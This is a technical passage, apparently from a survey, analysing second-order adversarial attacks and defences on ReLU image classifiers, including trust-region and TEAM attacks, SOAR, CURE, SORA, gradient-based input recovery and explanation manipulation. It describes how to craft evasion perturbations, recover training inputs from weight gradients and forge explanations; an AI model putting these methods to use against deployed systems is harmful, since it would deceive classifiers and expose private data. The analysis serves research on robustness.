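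*Stochastic Subgradient Descent on a Generic Definable Function Converges to a Minimizer* (2021) shows that, after almost any small linear tilt, each critical point of a broad class of Lipschitz functions is a local minimum, an "active strict saddle" or a "sharply repulsive" point. *Stochastic Subgradient Descent Escapes Active Strict Saddles on Weakly Convex Functions* (2021) gives the origin of |z| − y² as an example of an active strict saddle. This function has a kink along the line z = 0, and on that line it equals −y², whose second derivative is negative. A ReLU classifier trained with cross-entropy has no saddles of this type, because its logits are affine along a kink and so the loss restricted to the kink is convex.

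The origin of |y| − |x| is sharply repulsive. The slope has length at least 1 everywhere nearby, and the second derivative along a smooth curve through the origin never reveals the saddle. Noise does not always move an optimiser away from such a point. *Stochastic Subgradient Descent at Sharply Repulsive Points* (2026) constructs an example in which noisy descent converges to one, although lower points lie arbitrarily close. The usual problem for an attacker is that software that sets ReLU′(0) to 0 returns a zero gradient at the origin of |y| − |x|, so an attack that starts there without random noise never moves.

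### Why non-negative curvature does not imply convexity

A function of one variable is convex if its slope never decreases. A second derivative that is non-negative almost everywhere guarantees this within each smooth piece, but the slope can still drop from one piece to the next. For example, the function −|x| has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at x = 0, where its slope falls from 1 to −1.

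The missing premise is that the change in the gradient between two points equals the integral of the Hessian along the line between them. This holds for L-smooth functions, so an L-smooth function whose Hessian is positive semidefinite almost everywhere is convex. A continuous gradient is not enough. If a function's slope is minus the Cantor function, the slope is continuous and the second derivative is zero almost everywhere, but the slope falls from 0 to −1, so the function is not convex.

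ReLU is continuous, and the discontinuity that matters is in its slope. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that their networks are not convex in the input, but they attributed this to a discontinuity in ReLU itself and gave a sum of two step functions as an example. No ReLU network can compute a step exactly, because every ReLU network is continuous.

In a classifier, the slope drops at the kinks of neurons whose output lowers the loss, such as the first neuron in the two-input example. This neuron supports the correct class and is about to switch off at (0.7, 1.4). For an attacker moving in the gradient direction (−1, 3), the slope in that direction falls from 2.92 to 1.46 at the kink. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 0.70 on one side of the kink and 0.35 on the other, but the attacker cannot infer the drop from either value.

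Automatic differentiation libraries treat the second derivative of ReLU as zero everywhere, including at the kink. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh stress that this is a computing convention, and that the theory of conservative gradients does not justify it for second derivatives. Integrating the returned gradient recovers the change in the loss, even across kinks, but integrating the returned Hessian does not recover the change in the gradient, because the Hessian omits the gradient's jumps at kinks.

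### Repeated gradient steps in one linear region

The Hessian does describe how an attack behaves before it reaches a kink. In *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?*, Cheng, Xin and colleagues (2022) derived a formula for the perturbation after m steps of plain gradient ascent, which adds α times the gradient at each step without taking its sign or projecting the result.

Let g be the gradient at the original input. After a perturbation δ, the gradient is approximately g + Hδ. The first step is αg, and each later step is the previous one multiplied by I + αH. The steps form a geometric series. If H has eigenvalues λᵢ and unit eigenvectors vᵢ, and γᵢ is the component of g along vᵢ, the sum is

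δₘ = Σᵢ [((1 + αλᵢ)ᵐ − 1)/λᵢ] γᵢvᵢ.

With many tiny steps of total size β = αm, the factor in brackets becomes (exp(βλᵢ) − 1)/λᵢ. A single step of size β would multiply every component of the gradient by β, but many small steps multiply the components with large eigenvalues by much more. If β = 0.4, for example, the factor is 5.4 for an eigenvalue of 10 and 0.49 for an eigenvalue of 1. As β grows, the perturbation turns from the direction of the gradient towards the leading eigenvector.

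Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, give the same formula and add that the factor is αm when λᵢ = 0. This case is never needed for a ReLU classifier with cross-entropy, because the loss is constant along the directions with zero eigenvalues and the gradient has no component there. For a confident prediction with a nearly rank-one Hessian, the leading eigenvector is parallel to the gradient, so the extra steps lengthen the perturbation without changing its direction much.

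The table shows the formula's results for the two-input example, starting from (1, 0.5) and taking infinitely many tiny steps. The last column shows the results of following the actual gradient.

| Total step size β | One step | Closed form | Actual perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (−0.04, 0.11) | (−0.04, 0.13) | (−0.04, 0.13) |
| 0.4 | (−0.15, 0.45) | (−0.25, 0.75) | (−0.25, 0.75) |
| 1 | (−0.38, 1.13) | (−1.52, 4.57) | (0.23, 1.96) |

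The formula is accurate up to β = 0.4. At β ≈ 0.46, the attack reaches the kink at (0.7, 1.4), where the first neuron switches off and the gradient changes direction from (−1, 3) to (1, 2). The formula continues along the old direction and grows exponentially, whereas the real gradient cannot grow much once the wrong class has nearly all the probability.

These two errors correspond to two assumptions that Zhang and colleagues state separately. The first is that the perturbation does not significantly change which neurons are active. The second is that a second-order expansion describes the loss. This expansion treats H as constant, although the probabilities in A change along the perturbation. The first assumption fails when the attack leaves the linear region, unless the effects of the kinks it crosses cancel. By the earlier rough estimate for a random network, the nearest kink is about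 one ten-thousandth of a normal budget away, so an ordinary attack would leave the region on its first step.

Cheng and colleagues checked the formula on small networks they had trained adversarially on MNIST. They ran the attack once with the active neurons frozen and once without. In seven fully connected networks of two to five layers, the average relative error was at most 0.0024% with frozen neurons and between 0.9% and 5.5% without. Nearly all the error therefore came from neurons switching on or off.

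An error of a few per cent may reflect weak attacks rather than the accuracy of the formula, because the closed form and the real perturbation both approach βg as β shrinks. In the two-input example, the error within the linear region is 0.3% at β = 0.1, more than 100 times the largest error with frozen neurons. This suggests that the probabilities hardly moved during the MNIST attacks.

The formula also does not describe the usual max-norm PGD, which replaces the gradient with its sign. Both papers treat the sign step as a rough approximation to a gradient step. In the two-input example, the sign of the gradient is (−1, 1) throughout the linear region, so PGD moves in a straight line that is not parallel to the gradient, and no amplification occurs.

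Zhang and colleagues use the formula to explain why perturbations from multi-step attacks often transfer poorly to other networks. They measure the interactions between a perturbation's pixels, meaning how much the pixels depend on one another for their effect. They approximate the total interaction as δᵀHδ and prove that multi-step attacks produce a larger total than single-step attacks. On 50 ImageNet photographs, perturbations with stronger interactions transferred less well, but the interactions were measured by running the network on parts of each perturbation, so the measurements include the effect of every kink crossed. In the proof, where no neuron switches, the interactions come entirely from softmax and would be zero if the attacker used the margin as the loss.

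## Second-order evasion attacks and curvature over a finite step

The exact Hessian of a ReLU classifier includes the curvature of the softmax but not the kinks that a finite step may cross. Several attacks and defences use second derivatives anyway, usually with reported gains over first-order methods. Some of these gains come from better step sizes or extra computation, and others come from comparing gradients at two separate points, which does pick up kinks between them.

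### Attacks built on a quadratic model

A second-order attack approximates the change in the loss near x by the quadratic

Q(δ) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient and H the input Hessian, and looks for the δ within the budget that makes Q largest. For a 224 × 224 colour image, H has about 23 billion entries, so practical attacks never write it down. They use products of H with a vector, each of which costs at least about as much as another gradient.

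Miyato and colleagues introduced virtual adversarial training in 2015. It looks for the small change to the input that most alters the network's predicted probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. It then trains the network so that its predictions change less under that perturbation. The method needs no labels, so it can also train on unlabelled images.

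The divergence is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so its gradient there is zero and only the quadratic term differs between directions. Under a limit on its Euclidean norm, the best δ points along the leading eigenvector of H. Power iteration finds this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H. Virtual adversarial training usually multiplies only once, and it estimates the product by taking the gradient of the divergence a tiny distance along the vector and dividing by that distance.

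Miyato and colleagues assume that the probabilities are twice differentiable almost everywhere, but their method needs a weaker assumption. In the Hessian decomposition, the curvature of each logit is multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that logit. For this divergence, the slope is the perturbed probability minus the original one, which is zero at δ = 0. The Hessian there is therefore JᵀAJ, which contains only first derivatives of the network, so the method uses the same kind of information for a ReLU network as for a GELU network. Researchers usually evaluate the method by the accuracy of the trained classifier, which does not measure whether the perturbation is stronger than a first-order one.

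*Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that builds a quadratic model of the margin and finds the step within a given radius that most lowers the predicted margin. The attack then directly compares the actual change in the margin with the predicted change. If the ratio of actual to predicted change is above 0.9, it enlarges the radius for the next step, and if the ratio is below 0.5, it shrinks the radius. When the model includes a Hessian, the Lanczos algorithm finds the step from Hessian–vector products.

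For ReLU networks, the trust-region attack drops the Hessian because the margin is piecewise linear and its second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The ratio test can still detect a kink. If an attacker tries to raise x − 3·ReLU(x − 0.1) from x = 0 with a step of 0.3, the predicted change is 0.3 but the actual change is −0.3. The ratio of actual to predicted change is therefore −1, and the radius shrinks. However, the attack keeps the bad step, which a standard trust-region method would reject.

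The paper's main results come from this first-order version. The main competing method is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation by minimising the perturbation's size plus a penalty for failing to fool the network. On VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with ReLU activations, the trust-region attack found perturbations of similar size up to 37.5 times faster, without using the network's curvature.

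Yao and colleagues tested the Hessian on two CIFAR-10 networks, a fully connected network and a version of AlexNet, both with the smooth activation Swish. They fixed the radius at 1, so steps could differ only in direction. The table shows the accuracy remaining after a given number of steps.

| Steps | Fully connected, first-order | Fully connected, second-order | AlexNet, first-order | AlexNet, second-order |
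|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.63% | 47.84% | 51.51% | 50.96% |
| 2 | 33.70% | 33.37% | 28.17% | 26.97% |
| 3 | 22.24% | 21.49% | 12.45% | 10.73% |
| 4 | 13.76% | 13.30% | 5.53% | 4.11% |
| 5 | 8.13% | 7.39% | 2.61% | 1.79% |
| 10 | 0.27% | 0.20% | 0.46% | 0.44% |

The second-order attack was stronger in every comparison except the first step on the fully connected network. Curvature therefore provides some useful information here, but the largest gain was 1.7 percentage points. Adding one more first-order step always helped at least as much as using the Hessian, on both networks and at every step count that allows the comparison. A second-order step needs a gradient and at least one Hessian–vector product, so it takes roughly as much computation as two first-order steps, or more. With equal computation, the first-order attack would almost certainly have been stronger.

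### TEAM and its Gauss–Newton shortcut

*TEAM* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applies the quadratic model to a single class's logit or probability. An untargeted attack lowers the correct class's score, and a targeted attack raises another class's score. The solver adds a multiple of the constraint ‖δ‖ ≤ C to the objective and solves the resulting dual problem. C starts at 0.5 and increases in steps of 0.1 until the network makes the desired mistake.

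The test networks have two convolutional layers with ReLU and max-pooling, followed by a sigmoid layer of 200 neurons for MNIST or 256 for CIFAR-10. The layers before the sigmoid layer are piecewise linear, so each sigmoid neuron adds one rank-one term to a logit's Hessian. On MNIST, the Hessian therefore has rank at most 200 in a 784-dimensional input space, and it doesn't capture any of the kinks in the convolutional layers.

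Qian and colleagues argue that the gradients of real networks are very rough and that the quadratic is easier to optimise because it is smooth. The quadratic is smooth only because it omits that roughness, and the perturbation still has to work on the real network. The attack also expands only once, at the original image, and uses that expansion for steps that average 1.84 in length on MNIST.

The dual problem is also flawed as written, because the penalty grows in proportion to ‖δ‖, while a direction of negative curvature lowers the quadratic in proportion to ‖δ‖². If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, the inner minimum is therefore minus infinity for every multiplier. Negative eigenvalues are likely because the sigmoid is convex on one side of zero and concave on the other. For Euclidean budgets, squaring the norm in the constraint would fix this, and the dual would then give the exact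 optimum even if the quadratic is not convex.

To avoid computing the Hessian, TEAM offers a Gauss–Newton version that replaces H with ggᵀ, where g is now the gradient of the class score f. This matrix has rank one, so it needs damping before anyone can invert it. With damping μ, the step is proportional to

(ggᵀ + μI)⁻¹ g f = f g / (‖g‖² + μ),

which is parallel to the gradient. The damping that TEAM specifies is minus the smallest eigenvalue of ggᵀ, which is zero for any input with more than one number, so the matrix stays singular. If a pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse, the step becomes f g/‖g‖², the distance at which a linear model of f reaches zero. DeepFool, an older first-order attack, uses the same formula to reach a linearised decision boundary. The shortcut thus discards the second-order information and keeps an automatic step length.

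The version with the full Hessian had a success rate 3.8 percentage points higher than the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, with an average perturbation of 1.84 instead of 2.21. On CIFAR-10 the advantage was 0.8 points, with an average perturbation of 0.70 instead of 0.75. But Qian and colleagues set the Carlini–Wagner attack's trade-off constant to 1, while TEAM enlarged its budget for each image until it succeeded. Attackers normally search for that constant for each image too. The gap in success rates may well reflect this unequal tuning, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the Hessian.

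### Hessian-free adversarial training

*Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by an overlapping group, uses a quadratic model Q of the loss to create training examples. Setting the derivative of Q to zero gives δ = −H⁻¹g, but the paper writes the direction as H⁻¹g, without the minus sign.

The sign matters because a stationary point can be a maximum or a minimum. If H is negative definite, −H⁻¹g leads to the maximum of the quadratic and H⁻¹g points downhill. For a ReLU classifier with cross-entropy, the curvature is never negative, so −H⁻¹g would lead to a minimum, and the printed direction, H⁻¹g, raises the loss. H⁻¹g still does not lead to a maximum, because a convex quadratic has its maximum at the edge of the budget.

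H is also not invertible for such a network, since its rank is at most the number of classes minus one. The solver, GMRES, avoids forming the inverse by finding the linear combination δ of g, Hg, H²g and so on that makes Hδ as close as possible to g. With ten classes and ReLU activations, at most nine of these vectors are independent, so further products add no new directions.

The resulting direction is the gradient g with its component along each eigenvector of H divided by the corresponding eigenvalue, so it favours directions with little curvature. Many small gradient steps instead amplify the components with large eigenvalues. With two classes, H has only one nonzero eigenvalue and g lies along the corresponding eigenvector, so both methods give the gradient direction.

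Qian and colleagues report that training on these examples gave more robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks than training on first-order examples. Each step of their method needs several Hessian–vector products, so a comparison at equal numbers of steps would favour it. PGD also adjusts to curvature, without computing it, by taking a new gradient at each point it reaches.

### Finite-step curvature

Finite-step curvature is the change in the gradient between two points, divided by the distance between them. For a smooth function, it equals the average second derivative along the line between the points. For a ReLU network, the gradient also jumps at kinks on the line, so the curvature equals that average plus a second term, the sum of the jumps divided by the distance.

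For ReLU(x − 0.1) at x = 0, the exact second derivative is 0. A step of 0.05 stays on the flat side of the kink, so the finite-step curvature is also 0. A step of 0.2 crosses the kink, so the gradient changes from 0 to 1 and the finite-step curvature is 1/0.2 = 5. Exact differentiation cannot find this kink because it uses only values arbitrarily close to x.

The quadratic prediction in the table, ½ch² for a step h, uses the finite-step curvature c in place of the second derivative.

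| Step | Finite-step curvature | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.11 | 9.1 | 0.055 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The prediction in effect averages the slopes at the two ends of the step. It is exact at 0.2 because the kink lies halfway along the step. Elsewhere it is approximate, but a kink where the slope jumps by C causes an error of at most Ch/2. This is half the worst-case error of a prediction from the starting gradient alone.

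A finite-step curvature depends on the step length, so it is meaningful only when that length is given. A very short step usually crosses no kinks and gives the exact second derivative, but in the rare cases where it crosses one, it gives a huge value. Suppose that kinks lie at random along a line, with ρ per unit of length, and that each raises the slope by c. The average finite-step curvature is then ρc for every step length h, but its standard deviation is c√(ρ/h), which grows as h shrinks. With 57 kinks per unit of length, as in the earlier random network, the standard deviation is 13% of the average for a step of 1 and 132% for a step of 0.01.

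An attack that takes large steps therefore needs gradients measured at points about one step apart. Attacks that extract a network's weights from its outputs also use finite differences, but to locate individual kinks.

### SOAR's defence of its Taylor expansion

*SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) uses curvature for defence. It approximates the worst loss within the budget by a second-order Taylor expansion, bounds the maximum of that expansion, and adds the bound to the training loss. The bound requires the product of the Hessian with a random vector, which *SOAR* estimates from the gradients at two points 0.01 apart.

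Their derivation assumes a twice-differentiable loss, but their network uses ReLU. They say they can still use the Hessian, as well as the gradient, because a ReLU's input is very unlikely to be exactly zero. They also point out that they never compute the exact Hessian.

The first argument establishes only that the derivatives exist at almost every input. The regulariser has to predict the loss at the end of the attacker's step, and that prediction can fail if the step crosses a kink. Ma and colleagues also cite the mean value theorem, under which a second-order expansion is exact if the Hessian is evaluated at a suitable point along the step. The theorem requires a twice-differentiable function. For ReLU(x − 0.1) and a step from 0 to 0.3, the expansion predicts no change wherever the Hessian is evaluated, but the true change is 0.2.

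Their second argument is stronger than they make it. The difference between two gradients taken 0.01 apart measures curvature over a finite step, including any kinks in between. The network, ResNet-10, has about 311,000 ReLUs per image. If the rough estimate for random neurons scales to this network, a step of 0.01 in a random direction crosses more than a dozen kinks. The regulariser would then partly penalise kinks, which it could not do with the exact Hessian. But the measurement covers a step of only 0.01, while a max-norm budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows a Euclidean step of up to 1.74. The curvature estimate is useful at that distance only if the first 0.01 is typical of the rest.

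The bound also has two problems unrelated to kinks. It covers a Euclidean ball that contains the max-norm box, and by the end of training PGD reached an average loss of 20.2 in the ball but only 7.0 in the box. The proof also treats the average length of a random vector as equal to its root-mean-square length, which makes the stated bound about 20% too low for a rank-one matrix.

A more serious problem appears even for logistic regression, which is smooth. When the model is confident and correct, cross-entropy has almost no gradient or curvature at the original image, so a regulariser computed there is small even if the loss rises steeply further away. Ma and colleagues observed this in networks trained with such a regulariser, which gave their top class an average probability of 99.99%. The networks kept 89.2% accuracy under PGD, but only 2.9% on adversarial images made with another network.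 Ma and colleagues reduced the problem by moving each image with one PGD step and computing the regulariser there.

The table compares the final version with ordinary training on PGD examples and with FOAR, which is the same idea with only the first-order term. All three use ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The last four rows are the components of AutoAttack.

| Attack | PGD training | FOAR | SOAR |
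|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 65.8% | 88.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 42.9% | 32.3% | 56.1% |
| Adaptive PGD on cross-entropy | 41.6% | 31.2% | 53.4% |
| Adaptive PGD on differences between logits, targeted | 39.0% | 27.6% | 18.3% |
| Search for the nearest decision boundary, targeted | 39.7% | 27.9% | 20.2% |
| Random search without gradients | 47.8% | 35.9% | 35.9% |

Adding the second-order term to FOAR raises accuracy by 24 percentage points under PGD but lowers it by 9 under the strongest attack. At a budget of 4/255, SOAR does better than FOAR against the strongest attack (52.6% versus 46.9%), which would be consistent with an expansion that is accurate only for shorter steps. PGD training still does better than both at that budget, with 60.1%.

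In Ma and colleagues' own tests, under a Euclidean budget of 1.74, SOAR was 12 percentage points more accurate than PGD training when the attack used cross-entropy. When the attack used logit differences instead, SOAR's accuracy was 1.0% and PGD training's was 22.0%. Ma and colleagues suggest that SOAR may overfit to attacks on cross-entropy, partly mask gradients, or rely on an inaccurate expansion. They point out that attacks without gradients did not reduce its accuracy to zero, so masking cannot explain all of the improvement.

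### CURE and SmoothHess

CURE, a curvature regulariser that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed in 2018, preceded SOAR. It penalises

‖∇J(x + hz) − ∇J(x)‖²,

where z is a unit vector in the direction of the FGSM step. This is the squared finite-step curvature along z, times h². CURE uses a step h of roughly the same length as the attack, so the penalty covers the kinks an attacker would cross. The motivation was an observation that training on adversarial examples makes the eigenvalues of the input Hessian smaller. On a ReLU network, though, the penalty can fall even if those eigenvalues stay the same, because it also responds to jumps at kinks.

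CURE's reported accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255 was 36.3% for a ResNet-18 and 41.4% for a larger WideResNet, but Ma and colleagues could not reproduce the reported results with either a public implementation or their own. Given what happened to SOAR, a PGD result alone would not establish how robust such a network is.

SmoothHess, which Torop and colleagues introduced in 2023 mainly to measure how input features interact, averages over Gaussian noise instead of choosing one direction. It estimates the Hessian of the smoothed function f_σ(x) = E[f(x + n)], where n is noise with standard deviation σ in each input. By Stein's lemma, that Hessian is

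E[n ∇f(x + n)ᵀ] / σ².

The formula contains only first derivatives, so ordinary gradients of the ReLU network are enough. The smoothed function has derivatives of every order, even though f has kinks.

Subtracting ∇f(x) from the gradient in the formula does not change the average, because the noise has mean zero. In one dimension, the smoothed second derivative is therefore an average of finite-step curvatures over steps n, weighted by n²/σ². Longer steps get more weight, so a very short step across a kink does not dominate the estimate.

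For ReLU(x − 0.1) at 0, smoothing with noise of σ = 0.1 gives a slope of 0.16 and a second derivative of 2.4. For a step of 0.3, the second-order estimate from these values is a change of 0.156. The true change is 0.2, and the estimate from ReLU's own derivatives is 0. With σ = 0.02, the smoothed second derivative is only 0.00007, because the kink is five standard deviations away. σ plays the same role here as the step length in CURE.

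CURE uses one extra gradient to measure curvature along a direction an attacker is likely to take. SmoothHess estimates curvature in all directions, which requires many gradients. In a high-dimensional input space, random noise seldom points along the direction of an attack, so if the network curves more sharply in that direction, SmoothHess can average out much of that curvature.

### Catastrophic overfitting and SORA

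Training on PGD examples is slow because each update needs several gradients. Training on FGSM examples needs only one extra gradient, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero within about an epoch while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above the accuracy on unaltered images. The network has learned to classify the points that FGSM reaches, but much of the space between those points and the original images has become vulnerable.

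*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) examined this by attacking such a network with FGSM steps of different sizes. The network's accuracy was high at 6/255, near the training budget of 8/255, but dropped sharply at 2/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting. The loss x − 3·ReLU(x − 0.1) has a similar shape, rising until x = 0.1 and then falling.

PertAlign, a measure for detecting the failure early, is the cosine between the gradient that produces the attack and the gradient at the attacked image. Training already computes nearly all of both gradients, so PertAlign adds almost no computation. In one CIFAR-10 run with FGSM, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. GradAlign, an older measure that compares the gradients at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy, fell at about the same time but needs extra computation.

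The lemma behind PertAlign connects it to the Hessian. After a step αv, the gradient is approximately g + αHv. Only the part of αHv perpendicular to g turns the gradient, through an angle of about α‖(Hv)⊥‖/‖g‖. The cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖g‖².

SORA, the training method, also uses the second gradient to set the step size. For an FGSM step of size α, let p be the sign of g and g′ the gradient after the step. If the loss is quadratic and curves downward along p, its maximum is at

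α* = α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁),

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's components. If p·g′ is at least ‖g‖₁, the loss is not levelling off, and SORA uses the largest permitted step, 2ε. In practice it replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, averages the ratio over batches, and draws a random step between 0 and α* for each pixel value.

The table gives results for PreActResNet-18 on PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue, averaged over three runs with ε = 8/255. N-FGSM is FGSM training with stronger random noise, and ELLE penalises nonlinearity in the loss.

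| Training method | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 80.8% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 55.4% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| ELLE | 79.8% | 50.2% | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 55.6% | 43.6% | 35.5% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 83.5% | 55.3% | 47.5% | 40.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 77.6% | 57.6% | 54.5% | 50.7% |

SORA avoided the collapse and, unlike SOAR, kept most of its robustness under AutoAttack. The adaptive step seems to matter on this dataset. In an ablation, removing it lowered accuracy under PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, whereas removing the random sampling made almost no difference.

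The step size did not matter on CIFAR-10, where SORA chose the maximum after the first few batches. Its accuracy under PGD was 48.6%, about the same as N-FGSM's 48.7%, so any advantage on that dataset comes from something other than curvature. Teymourian and colleagues also used PathMNIST to calibrate the two constants that control the adaptation. Raising the numerator from 0.02 to 0.05 reduced accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST to 19.9%. On TissueMNIST, where they tuned nothing, SORA scored 47.1% under AutoAttack and N-FGSM scored 48.2% with the same architecture.

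### The SORA lemma on a ReLU network

The lemma places no smoothness condition on the classifier, but its proof expands the gradient in a Taylor series with a remainder of order α². The expansion requires a Hessian that exists along the whole step and changes at a limited rate. PreActResNet-18 uses ReLU, so its gradient has jumps. A small α also doesn't guarantee a short step. With an α of 8/255, or about 0.03, the sign step on a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 1.74.

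In the two-input example, the lemma fails once the step crosses a kink. Within the starting region, Hv is parallel to g for every v, so the lemma predicts a PertAlign of exactly 1 for any step. An FGSM step of 0.4 from (1, 0.5) gives 1. At a step of 0.5, the first neuron switches off and the gradient's direction changes from (−1, 3) to (1, 2), so a step of 0.6 gives a PertAlign of 0.71.

Kinks also change how PertAlign should depend on step size. In the random network with 10,000 neurons, a step of length 1 changed the gradient by about 11% of its length, which gives a misalignment, 1 − PertAlign, of about 0.006. Halving the step halves the number of kinks crossed. Because the jumps point in unrelated directions, their combined squared length also halves, and so does the misalignment, whereas under the lemma it would fall to a quarter. Measuring PertAlign at several step sizes could therefore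 help show whether kinks or smooth curvature dominate in a trained network.

The step-size formula depends even more heavily on kinks. The cross-entropy loss of a ReLU classifier is convex within each linear region, so the slope along the step can fall only at a kink. With an exact Hessian, the formula would therefore always return the maximum step. For x − 3·ReLU(x − 0.1) at x = 0, that would mean moving to 0.3, the worst choice available. Using the gradient at 0.3, which is −2, the formula instead gives α* = 0.3/(1 + 2) = 0.1, the location of the maximum. The exact match is a coincidence, since a trial step of 0.2 gives 0.067, but both results are far better than 0.3.

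SORA was therefore probably responding to kinks when it shortened its steps on PathMNIST. Batch normalisation may have contributed, because during training it divides by statistics of the current batch, which adds some smooth curvature. Either way, SORA measures the gradient after a real step, and this measurement is valid even where the lemma doesn't hold.

However, catastrophic overfitting can occur without kinks. Teymourian and colleagues also trained a small vision transformer, an architecture that normally uses GELU. FGSM training did not collapse on CIFAR-10, but it did on PathMNIST, where accuracy was 82.4% under FGSM and 8.2% under PGD. A smooth loss can also rise and fall again within the perturbation budget, and the gradient at the starting point does not reveal that either.

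## Attacks that differentiate a gradient

An evasion attack can use second derivatives, but it can also raise the loss without them. Some other attacks need second derivatives because the quantity they optimise contains a gradient. For example, an attacker who manipulates a gradient-based explanation needs to know how the gradient changes with the input, which is a second derivative.

The logits of a ReLU network have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, which makes some of these attacks fail, but others still work well. The outcome depends mainly on whether the objective contains the gradient with respect to the input or with respect to the weights.

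### One hidden layer

Take a network with hidden neurons hⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) and logits zₖ = Σⱼ vₖⱼhⱼ. Let dⱼ be the slope of ReLU at neuron j, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. The gradient of a logit with respect to the input is

∇ₓzₖ = Σⱼ vₖⱼ dⱼ wⱼ.

The input x affects the right-hand side only through the slopes dⱼ, which are constant within a linear region. The gradient is therefore constant there too, and an attacker who differentiates it with respect to x gets zero in every direction.

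For the weight gradient, let eⱼ be the rate at which the loss rises with neuron j's output, also called the error at that neuron. Then

∂ℓ/∂wⱼ = eⱼ dⱼ x and ∂ℓ/∂bⱼ = eⱼ dⱼ.

The gradient ∂ℓ/∂wⱼ contains the input x as a factor. If x moves by a small u, the gradient changes by about dⱼ[eⱼu + (∇ₓeⱼ·u)x]. The first term in the brackets is present even if neither the network nor the loss has any curvature. The second comes from the softmax and the logarithm.

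The table shows the difference for the two-input network. All three inputs lie in the same linear region, and their correct class is 1. The last two columns treat the first neuron's bias as a trainable weight with value 0.

| Input | Gradient of logit 1 with respect to the input | Gradient of the loss with respect to the first neuron's weights | Gradient of the loss with respect to its bias |
|---|---|---|---|
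| (1, 0.5) | (2, −1) | (−0.378, −0.189) | −0.378 |
| (1.3, 0.6) | (2, −1) | (−0.491, −0.227) | −0.378 |
| (0.8, 0.7) | (2, −1) | (−0.460, −0.402) | −0.574 |

The first two inputs have the same loss and input gradient but different weight gradients. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the input exactly. For example, (−0.491, −0.227)/(−0.378) gives (1.3, 0.6). This method requires only one active neuron with a nonzero error. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general version for fully connected layers, in which not every layer needs a bias.

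An explanation based on a class probability is a partial exception to the first result, because the softmax adds curvature. With two classes, this curvature changes only the gradient's length within a linear region. In the two-input network, the gradient of the first class's probability always points along (1, −3), so the relative importance of the two inputs never changes. With more classes, the direction can change, but the gradient remains a weighted sum of the fixed logit gradients.

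### Manipulating an explanation

A gradient explanation scores each pixel by how strongly it affects the network's output. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues showed that an attacker can make this explanation look like almost any chosen picture. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog so that its explanation matched that of a photograph of a cat, while the network still recognised the dog.

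Let g(x) be the network's output, h(x) the explanation and hᵗ the target explanation. The attack uses gradient descent on the altered image x′ to minimise

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖².

The second term, weighted by γ, keeps the output close to the original. After each step, the attack clips the pixels to valid values.

If h is the gradient of a logit, the first term is constant within each linear region and jumps at the kinks. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, however far the explanation is from its target. Dombrowski and colleagues got around this by replacing ReLU with softplus during the optimisation. For the one-layer network, the derivative of the explanation then becomes

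Σⱼ vₖⱼ · βS(βaⱼ)(1 − S(βaⱼ)) · wⱼwⱼᵀ,

where aⱼ is neuron j's weighted sum and S is the sigmoid. The middle factor is large only when aⱼ is close to zero, so the signal comes from neurons that are about to switch on or off. These are the neurons that would change the ReLU network's explanation if the image moved a little further.

β determines how close to zero a neuron's weighted sum aⱼ must be for the neuron to contribute substantially. Beyond |aⱼ| = 3/β, a neuron contributes less than a fifth of what it would at zero. If the weighted sums follow a standard normal distribution, about 24% of neurons lie within that distance for β = 10, but only 2.4% for β = 100. With a low β, more neurons therefore contribute substantially to the attacker's signal, but that signal describes a network whose explanations are less like the original's.

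Dombrowski and colleagues raised β from 10 to 100 during the attack, multiplying it by the same factor at each step. The attack also worked with a fixed β, but the results were slightly worse. For DenseNet-121 they had to use a range of 30 to 300, because the softplus network's explanations did not resemble the ReLU network's at lower values. The approximation errors probably add up over the many layers.

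They then tested the altered images on the original ReLU network, the one they wanted to fool, and the attack still worked well despite the substitution. They attacked 100 ImageNet photographs on VGG-16 for each of six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, the median change in the output was around 0.001, and the explanations closely resembled their targets on all three similarity measures. Results were comparable on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

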